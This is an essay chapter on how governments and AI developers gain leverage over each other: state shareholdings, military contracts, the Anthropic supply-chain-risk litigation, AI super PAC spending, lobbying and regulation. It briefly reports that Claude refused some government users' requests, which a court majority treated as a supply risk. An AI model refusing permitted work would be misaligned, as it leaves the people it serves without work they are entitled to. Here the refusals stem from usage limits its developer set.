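The third step of the claim is that governments come to depend on AI firms or to own parts of them. In August 2025, the US government took about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, and OpenAI has since discussed a similar arrangement for AI developers. Boeing had avoided taking on the government as a shareholder in 2020. Shares, contracts and permits can each give one side power over the other, so it matters in each case which side could still refuse the other.

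### The American stake in Intel

Congress had already set aside the $8.9 billion for Intel, mostly as grants for factories, so the company gave up shares for money it had expected to receive anyway. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past investments in China. Trump dropped the demand after the two met.

The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It did receive the right to buy another 5 percent of Intel at a fixed price if the company gives up majority ownership of its factory business, which discourages managers from selling that business. Otherwise the shares gave officials little formal control. Officials had already pressed Intel successfully before the government owned any shares, using powers every president has.

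The Intel shares did change what the government stands to gain. They had more than doubled in price by January 2026, and *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Trump said in May he should have asked for more. A president who is proud of an investment has a reason to help it succeed, perhaps by urging other companies to use Intel's factories. His administration has also taken stakes in IBM and in companies that work on quantum computing and critical minerals.

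### OpenAI's offer of 5 percent

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the US government 5 percent of its shares. At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion. Sam Altman wanted the other leading American developers to give the same percentage. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports that the shares would go into a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil income. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress.

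OpenAI had already proposed a "public wealth fund" in April that would give every citizen a share of the growth from AI. The sums are modest so far. $42.6 billion divided among about 340 million Americans is about $125 each, and paying out 5 percent of that a year would give each person about $6. Alaska's fund paid residents $1,000 each in 2025.

The timing of the July talks makes the offer look partly like a payment for protection. In June the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners officials approved. The June pressure can't be the whole explanation, because Altman had first raised the idea of a public stake in early 2025, according to a CNBC report that Avcioglu cites.

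Anthropic has since listed its shares on the stock market (HuffPost Greece, *Anthropic*, 30 November), so a public fund could now buy them at the market price. This would cost taxpayers money, whereas Altman's plan would cost them nothing at first. But by paying for the shares, the government would avoid owing the company a favour.

### What changes when a regulator owns shares

A government already gains from the profits of every company it taxes. If the tax rate on profits is t and the government owns a fraction s of the shares, a rule that costs the company one dollar of profit costs the public purse:

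t + s(1 − t)

At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, the government's share of each dollar of a firm's pre-tax profit is 21 cents without any stock and about 25 cents with a 5 percent stake. By this measure, the stake adds little to an existing conflict of interest.

The stake matters more when a decision moves business from one company to another. Suppose officials must choose which of two developers gets a licence worth $10 billion in profit. Tax revenue is the same either way, but a government that owns 5 percent of one developer is $395 million better off if it picks that one. Altman's plan to collect a 5 percent stake from every leading developer would remove this bias among them. It would still give the government a reason to favour all of them over a newcomer, or over an open-weight model that drives down their prices.

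Owning shares also makes a government's losses from regulation visible at once, whereas lower tax receipts arrive over several years and few people could trace them to one rule. If a safety rule cut the value of an $852 billion company by 20 percent, a government with a 5 percent stake would lose $8.5 billion. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that the reported offer raised questions about such conflicts of interest.

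Non-voting shares would stop ministers from using shareholder meetings to run the company. But the government would still have a reason to favor the company, because it would gain just as much from the company's profits. A separate fund with independent managers could weaken that incentive, especially if it held shares in the whole economy. Norway's fund cannot hold more than 10 percent of the votes in a listed company, and it invests only abroad, so Norwegian regulators seldom police the companies it owns. An American AI fund would instead hold shares in a few domestic companies that the US government regulates.

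Voters would notice a dividend from a public fund that owned stakes in AI companies, whatever the fund's legal structure. Alaska pays its residents a dividend from a state fund, and candidates for governor have campaigned on raising it. If millions of families came to count on a cheque from AI companies, a politician who proposed a costly rule for those companies would have to explain why the cheque was going to shrink. The fund would spread the income from AI more widely, as intended, but it could also give the firms many more defenders.

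### Foreign states as investors

MGX is an investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. MGX has invested in the competing AI firms OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it helped found a data-centre venture with BlackRock and Microsoft. Qatar's state fund also owns part of Anthropic.

These holdings are too small for their owners to outvote other shareholders. But in a July 2025 message to staff that Wired published, Amodei wrote that such investors might still gain influence, because a company that hopes for their money in its next funding round will find it a bit harder to refuse them in the meantime. He decided to seek Gulf money anyway because he thought it would be hard to stay at the frontier without it. This risk should shrink as a developer finds other sources of funding, such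 as the stock market.

The Gulf states also need American export licences to buy large numbers of Nvidia's best chips. In 2025 the Emirates promised to invest heavily in the United States while negotiating for chips. The American government therefore has considerably more influence over Abu Dhabi's AI plans than Abu Dhabi has over American developers.

India's government has considered taking a stake in Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up that it chose in 2025 to build a national language model and supplied with subsidised computing. Sarvam is by far the more dependent party in this relationship. A stake might reduce concentration worldwide by helping an alternative to American models survive, but ministries could also feel obliged to use Sarvam's model when another is better.

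### What governments buy, and what they could replace

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements of the same size that summer. If the department spent the full amount, Anthropic would get an average of $25 million a quarter, about 0.25% of what it spent on computing and infrastructure in a recent quarter. No leading developer needs that money to survive, and the contracts are valuable mainly because they bring in other customers, including the many companies that work for the military.

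In February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, an unplanned test of the government's dependence on the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to the company's Claude models immediately and that the Treasury removed them within a week. One contractor switched to another developer's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Some offices first had to find out what relied on Claude, but the court's order describes no civilian service that collapsed.

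Classified military systems took longer. On 5 March the department gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the move was nearly complete. A government willing to accept some disruption could evidently replace a leading model in about seven months, while it kept using the old one.

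Governments may find it harder to switch AI suppliers in cybersecurity. By December 2026, Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams in the US public sector through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Some organisations in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many have been repaired. The consulting firm Booz Allen said one analyst with an earlier Mythos model had reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. If only one company had such a tool, a government would find a dispute with that company painful. OpenAI also sells a specialised security model, so for now there are at least two suppliers.

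Governments find it much harder to drop a supplier of hardware and infrastructure than a supplier of software. In June 2025 Trump quarrelled with Elon Musk and threatened to cancel his companies' contracts. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that they could not end most of them, because the Pentagon and NASA depended on the company's rockets and satellites. SpaceX has since merged with Musk's AI company. Cloud providers fall somewhere in between, because the Pentagon has four large ones but, like other cloud customers, can't switch quickly.

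AI firms need permissions that only governments can give. In 2025 the US Department of Energy offered four of its sites for data centres and power plants, and developers elsewhere need approval for power lines, turbines and water. Chip makers need export licences. Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the government received 25 percent of the sales. Officials are supposed to judge such exports by their effect on national security, but this arrangement also gives the government a financial reason to approve them, much as owning shares in Nvidia would.

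### How Anthropic and the Department of War fell out

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for them always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without a person's decision. The defence department knew about these limits when it gave the company a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting. In the autumn of 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

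Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency can legally buy records of people's movements from data brokers. It never had enough analysts to follow everyone in those records, but AI might be able to do that work.

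On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created with sabotage of military technology in mind. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. The threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

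Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the military to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. This was a far greater threat than losing the contract. Anthropic estimated that it would lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers asked what the measures meant for them.

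The department did not act as if it feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that a new contract was "very close". In April Anthropic briefed officials on the first Mythos model, and the White House discussed working with the company on it. The same month, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun to use the model.

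### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures later that month and ruled for the company in August. In September an appeals panel in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the department, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

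| | California, 27 August | Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law in question | A 2010 law on sensitive military systems, and the Constitution | A 2018 law on federal purchases of technology, and the Constitution |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
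| Practical result | Bars the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors | Lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and defence work |

Part of the disagreement is about wording. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works. The D.C. Circuit majority held that a developer does this when it trains a model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive.

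Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the department has installed it. The appeal judges were more concerned with what Anthropic might do before delivery. They pointed out that Claude had refused some government users' requests, and worried that a defence system might not work when soldiers needed it. That worry is reasonable about the next version of any supplier's model. But the department tests each version before using it, and Lin observed that its records contained no explanation of why such tests would miss the problem.

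Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

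### Who should be able to say no

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* gives the best argument for the government. Decisions about war should belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and nobody elected Amodei. A supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. The limits a company sets on the use of its technology can also change when its owners or finances change.

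Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, objected that contractors must now accept the secretary's terms or risk being treated as a threat to the country. CCIA, a trade association, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), which warns that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Everyone in the case agreed that the department could choose another supplier, but they disagreed about whether it could also punish the one that refused its terms.

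OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In a July statement quoted by Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI said that its contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If those clauses are as firm as Anthropic's were, the department punished one company for limits that it accepted from another. Amodei told his staff in February that the safeguards OpenAI had announced were "safety theater". The full contracts would help show how firm the clauses are, but outsiders have mostly had to rely on the companies' descriptions.

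One company's refusal is a weak check on a government when its competitors will take the work. Competition between developers protects customers from high prices, but it also lets a government choose the most compliant supplier. Anthropic's refusal made the demand public, so judges, legislators and voters could argue about it. A government with its own model of the same quality could have used it for surveillance without asking anyone outside government. People who want to nationalise AI to stop companies from gaining too much power would need another way to make such uses visible.

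The government held most of the power in this dispute, but its control over Anthropic was incomplete. The department removed Claude from its systems, but Anthropic kept both of its limits. The company survived largely because most of its customers are private and a court stopped the government from driving them away. A developer that earned most of its income from the military would have found it much harder to refuse.

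### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, four days after it lost in Washington, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and other outlets reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

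Some signatories have since supported measures that go further. On 20 October OpenAI wrote to California's governor in favour of a law requiring shutdown controls and annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. HuffPost Greece reports that Amodei called this a precaution and said no incident had caused it. Neither step is evidence that the accord works. A better test would be whether an outside auditor ever delays a model its developer wants to sell.

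A voluntary accord can still give the government influence. The president who oversees it also controls contracts, export licences and access to federal land, so a company may hesitate to leave. Anthropic could challenge its designation as a supply chain risk because Hegseth had to cite a law. If officials merely hinted that a cooperative company would get its licence faster, a judge would have little to examine.

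The firms might also gain from writing the rules with the government. If a thorough audit cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.05 percent of revenue at a company with sales of $100 billion, but half of revenue at one with sales of $100 million. Making a voluntary standard a legal requirement without exempting small developers would therefore protect the six signatories from new competitors. Regulatory capture often happens through rules that are sensible for the companies that helped draft them. But audits can also find dangers that a company has hidden or missed, so the possibility of capture is a reason to adjust the rules to a company's size and its models' abilities rather than to do without audits.

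### What the ruling party can do in China

The Chinese Communist Party can discipline technology companies with less resistance than the American government faces, and it has branches inside most large private firms. In 2021 state investors bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. The American government owns 10 percent of Intel but has no board seat, so the size of a stake is a poor guide to the control that comes with it.

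Officials have also used regulation to constrain companies without owning a stake in them. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later, they halted the stock market listing of his finance company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest share sale in history. The authorities fined Alibaba $2.8 billion the next year, and Ma later gave up control of Ant. Since 2023, China has required companies to submit AI services for a security assessment and register them before releasing them to the Chinese public.

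Ma and Amodei were both famous executives who criticised officials and faced government retaliation within days. Afterwards Amodei published essays, sued in two courts and won in one, and his company's value rose. Ma largely disappeared from public view for several years. The United States has some of the same powers as China, including export orders that can take a model off the market and a "golden share" that gives the president a veto over certain decisions at US Steel. The two countries differ mainly in the institutions that can stop a government from using these powers however it likes.

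Even in China, the ruling party and private technology companies depend on each other. The authorities relaxed their campaign against the companies when the economy slowed, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma and the founder of DeepSeek to a public meeting with business leaders. The party wants growth and domestic AI that can compete with American AI, and private companies provide much of both. But the party could still replace the people who run those companies, and they have no comparable power over it, so if AI helps to entrench anyone's power in China, it will probably be the party's.

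### Does it help that states are stronger?

The usual objection to step three is that states remain far more powerful than firms. The American evidence mostly supports this objection. Officials took Anthropic's best model off the market, pressured Intel into giving up shares, and removed a leading developer from military work. No company has exerted comparable power over a large state. SpaceX comes closest, since the government apparently depended on it too much to cancel most of its contracts.

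Governments do not yet depend on taxes from AI firms. *The Intelligence Curse* suggested treating it as a warning sign if these taxes provide about 30 percent of public revenue, which for the US federal government would be roughly $1.6 trillion a year. Raising that much at a 21 percent tax rate would require about $7.5 trillion in profits. Even if the $3 trillion of yearly revenue that Amodei imagines for the industry were all American profit, it would bring in $630 billion, or about 12 percent of federal revenue. Economic growth, military advantage and a rising stock market give the government stronger reasons to support the firms than the tax they pay.

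People who worry about a merger of state and firm can accept all of this. They fear what a president could do with AI companies that no longer refuse him, and a strong state makes that easier. Citizens gain nothing if a government defeats a developer and then uses the developer's models to watch them, or if a company stays independent and uses that independence to escape the law.

The objection is therefore strong against the idea that companies will rule on their own, but much weaker against the idea of an alliance led by officials. The evidence against such an alliance is that companies and officials still disagree in public. Judges have ruled both ways, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor. Anthropic also had thousands of customers whom the government did not control. If a few agencies became the main buyers of advanced AI, or if the appeals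 court let officials punish suppliers for refusing their demands, the next company to receive such an ultimatum would have less reason to refuse.

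## Political spending by AI firms, and the response of elections, legislatures and courts

Anthropic kept its limits on military use in 2026 partly because it could sue and a judge could stop the boycott Hegseth had announced. Step four of the claim predicts that courts, elections and workers will lose this power to obstruct. AI firms and their owners now spend far more on politics than they did two years ago. In that time, voters, state legislatures and judges have several times acted against the firms' wishes.

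### Lobbying in Washington

American companies report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. Eight large technology firms spent $71 million in 2025, according to a count by the campaign group Issue One, cited in Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Anthropic had spent more by the middle of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Quartz (2026). The second-quarter figures come mostly from Issue One (2026). The third-quarter figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) and, for Meta, from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

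| Millions of dollars | 2025 | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | Almost 6 | 5.9 |
| Nvidia | 5 to 6, depending on the count | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | Just under 3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Nvidia uses a tax-law definition of lobbying and the two developers use the lobbying statute's definition, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The sums are very small compared with the companies' other costs. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about 0.02 percent as much on lobbying as on computing and infrastructure.

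The filings list the bills a company discussed but not the side it took. Anthropic listed export controls and a bill that would make data-centre developers, not households, pay the electricity costs they cause. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), OpenAI lobbied on copyright, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Developers might need antitrust protection to warn one another about an attack or a dangerous flaw. But competitors who can talk freely about safety might also agree to delay a product or keep prices high, and that risk depends heavily on how narrowly Congress writes the exemption.

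### Three networks of campaign committees

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. Many super PACs work alongside a non-profit that can keep its donors secret.

Leading the Future, the largest AI political spending network, wants one federal law to override stricter state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI, gave the network $50 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. This is the clearest case so far of financiers and an AI firm's president funding the same political programme, though these financiers are venture investors rather than banks or bondholders.

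Public First formed to oppose Leading the Future and supports stricter safeguards. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to its parent non-profit, Public First Action, and that Amodei and several of his employees gave to Public First's committees. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that one of Meta's own committees spent over $1.2 million on state races in Texas alone.

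| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money announced or held | $140 million in commitments | Over $80 million raised by June 2026 | About $65 million held |
| Spending on federal candidates in official filings | $37.3 million | $26.4 million | Mainly in state races; $1.9 million tracked by June |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 | No comparable count |

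The figures for Meta deserve some caution because they come from an anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026). Public First's $26.4 million is the combined spending of its two main committees. The newsletter Transformer took the figures for each committee from official filings and published them in *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

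Both large networks claim to have spent much more than the filings attribute to particular candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First puts its total at over $63 million and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. The rest probably went to general advertising, state races and staff. Commitments can also exceed the money raised. Leading the Future's committees had reported raising $80.8 million, well short of the $140 million committed.

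Neither side is fully open about its money. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the election regulator that two Leading the Future committees had hidden their payments behind shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). Public First Action has named only one of its donors, Anthropic. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that half of the group's $80 million came from Anthropic, which is twice the $20 million that Anthropic has announced. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that Anthropic gave the $20 million on the condition that it not be used to influence federal elections, though the donation could still free up other money for that purpose.

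Elon Musk, the biggest political spender who runs an AI firm, is not part of any of the three networks. He put more than $445 million into the 2026 election, about twelve times what Leading the Future's committees spent on federal candidates. It would be wrong to count all of it as AI money, because he has many other interests, including rockets and cars. But his spending does mean that totals for "AI super PACs" understate what the richest owners of AI firms can spend.

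### The primary in New York's 12th district

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, as its first major target. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of advanced models, and was running for the Democratic nomination for a Manhattan seat. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* describes the first television advertisement against him, which claimed that his bill would "crush innovation" and tied him to the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. Popular Information found the link to Bankman-Fried inaccurate.

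One of the network's committees eventually spent $8.16 million against Bores, while a Public First committee spent $15.03 million for him. In June he lost to Micah Lasher, another assembly member and a former aide to Jerrold Nadler, the congressman who held the seat. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, even though the other side spent almost twice as much. One contest isn't enough to tell whether the attacks caused Bores's defeat. Lasher might have won without them, and Bores might have done worse without Public First's help.

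The campaign also provoked opposition. Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days to 30 June, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against the attacks on candidates who favour regulation (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, and Brockman then dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million. OpenAI still needs those employees, which gives them the sort of bargaining power that automation is supposed to remove.

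### The November results

Shaw (2026) found in *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* that, by April, industry groups had won nearly every primary they had spent money on. After that they became more cautious. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, from the newsletter HR NEWS (2026), cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending on contested general elections.

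Leading the Future's record of 41 winners out of 48, with two races still uncalled at the time, does not show that its money changed votes. The network put most of its general-election money into seats that looked safe. Suppose, hypothetically, that a donor backs 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 97 percent chance of winning, and 8 in close races, each with a 40 percent chance. The donor should expect 42 winners even if its money changes nobody's vote.

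The network's boldest exception was the roughly $5 million it spent on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two Republicans it backed in closer House races, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost. Democrats were winning across the country, so these defeats are weak evidence that AI money repels voters. For the same reason, the victories of Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who both wrote state AI laws, don't show that Public First's help was decisive.

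The two networks had favourites from opposite parties in Florida's 25th district. During the primaries, Leading the Future had supported the Democrat Jared Moskowitz and Public First had supported the Republican Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

Direct donations also go to likely winners. Citation Needed's *Elections* shows that AI companies and executives gave $108,887 to the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and $104,300 to the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Both hold very safe seats. Such donors may want a friendly hearing from whoever holds office, and a correlation between money and victory would be little evidence of whether they get one.

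Candidates may still disappoint their funders. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats it helped most, wants federal "guardrails" for AI.

The industry does have one structural advantage, as the network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block federal regulation. But the rule also protects state laws from Leading the Future, because overriding them would normally take 60 votes.

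### What money buys

Better studies separate the effect of money from the reasons for giving it. The economist Steven Levitt (1994) looked at House elections in which the same two candidates ran against each other more than once, which kept their talents and much about the district the same. An extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars raised a candidate's share of the vote by only about a third of a percentage point. The effect could be larger in a primary such as the one in New York, because voters can't rely on party labels.

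In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donors get more access. An activist group asked 191 congressional offices to discuss a bill with constituents who had donated to campaigns. The researchers randomly varied whether the request described these visitors as donors or only as constituents. Members of Congress and senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when the request described the visitors as donors. Because the descriptions were random, richer or better-informed visitors can't explain the difference.

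The experiment measured meetings, not votes. But access may matter more for AI than for many other subjects, because few legislators can judge a technical claim about a model without help, and the people best able to explain the claim often work for the model's developer.

Lobbyists' incomes also suggest that clients pay for connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office, although they knew as much about policy as before. But Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020) compared companies whose favoured candidates had barely won with companies whose candidates had barely lost, and found no sign that winning raised the companies' share prices. They studied ordinary corporate donations, which are far smaller than super PAC spending.

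In the most famous study of money and policy, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared what happened to 1,779 policy proposals from 1981 to 2002 with the views of people on middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income and organised interest groups. When they put all three into one statistical model, the views of the middle-income group had almost no separate effect.

Other political scientists dispute what this means. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that middle-income and rich people agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Gilens replies that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too have no influence of their own. His point is fair but hard to test, because the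 two groups disagree so rarely.

The dispute has less bearing on AI than either side's slogans suggest. In these studies, "the rich" are households at the 90th percentile of income, such as those of dentists and senior engineers, which earned about $146,000 in 2012. Nobody has comparable evidence on what a few dozen billionaires can obtain. The data also end before the 2010 court decisions that made super PACs possible.

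### Regulatory capture in AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences regulators. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the industry's funding of academic research, and nine its control over information. Many thought regulatory capture was more likely to produce weak rules or none than rules designed to keep out competitors. The interviews record what insiders believe is happening, and their agreement may partly come from reading the same news.

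Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had privately urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, and the final AI Act did not classify them that way. Smaller firms also lobbied with some success. The French developer Mistral had a former digital minister, Cédric O, among its advisers, and France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general models late in the negotiations. The three governments failed to remove the rules, and officials may have agreed with the companies' arguments for their own reasons.

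The RAISE Act also became weaker before it passed into law. The legislature's version would have required developers to ensure that their models created no unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped this duty and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. The industry had lobbied for changes like these, but Hochul also wanted the law to match California's.

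The government also influences AI firms' political spending. A person familiar with Trump's thinking told NBC News in October 2025 that it was "a slap in the face" for AI companies to fund Leading the Future, because it employed a Democratic strategist. The network's first advertisement for a candidate praised a "Trump Conservative" in Texas. The donors evidently had to worry about offending the president, which is consistent with the government being stronger than the firms allied with it.

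### State laws and the attempts to override them

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they will manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in immediate danger) and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. The fine is up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent $1 million on computing and infrastructure roughly every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine does. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

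These safety laws let outsiders see more of what developers do, but they don't reduce any firm's market share. SB 53 also provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which could help universities and small firms do without a hyperscaler, but it depends on separate funding from the legislature. Another California law, AB 325, in force since January, addresses market power directly by restricting the use of shared pricing software to fix prices.

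In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had argued for it, while Amodei publicly opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove its version of the ban. Congressional leaders then failed to attach a similar measure to a defence bill.

Trump turned to an executive order in December 2025, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration disliked. But an order cannot repeal a state law, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to do so. The two campaign networks were still fighting over whether Congress should after the November election, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. So far, a friendly president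 and well-funded companies have together failed to obtain the law they most wanted.

### What the European Union can now do

The European Union's AI Act covers any developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers must document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model could cause large-scale harm. Its developer must then also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft.

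Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes, and restrict the model or take it off the European market. It can fine a developer 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $100 billion, that would be $3 billion, three thousand times California's fine for one violation. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

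US policy will partly determine whether the Commission uses these powers against the largest American firms. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he said discriminated against American technology companies. If such threats work, an alliance between a government and its AI firms could weaken checks in countries where neither answers to voters.

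### Antitrust judgments and the FTC's inquiry

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Google had paid Apple and others more than $26 billion in 2021, mostly to be their default search engine. In September 2025 he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive contracts for its search engine and its AI assistant, Gemini. He also ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors.

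Unlike safety laws, the order disperses power by making it harder for Google to turn its monopoly in search into one in AI. But the order is modest, because Google can still pay phone makers to include Gemini as long as they remain free to include its rivals. Mehta was cautious partly because chatbots had begun to compete with search engines since the trial. Google appealed in January 2026.

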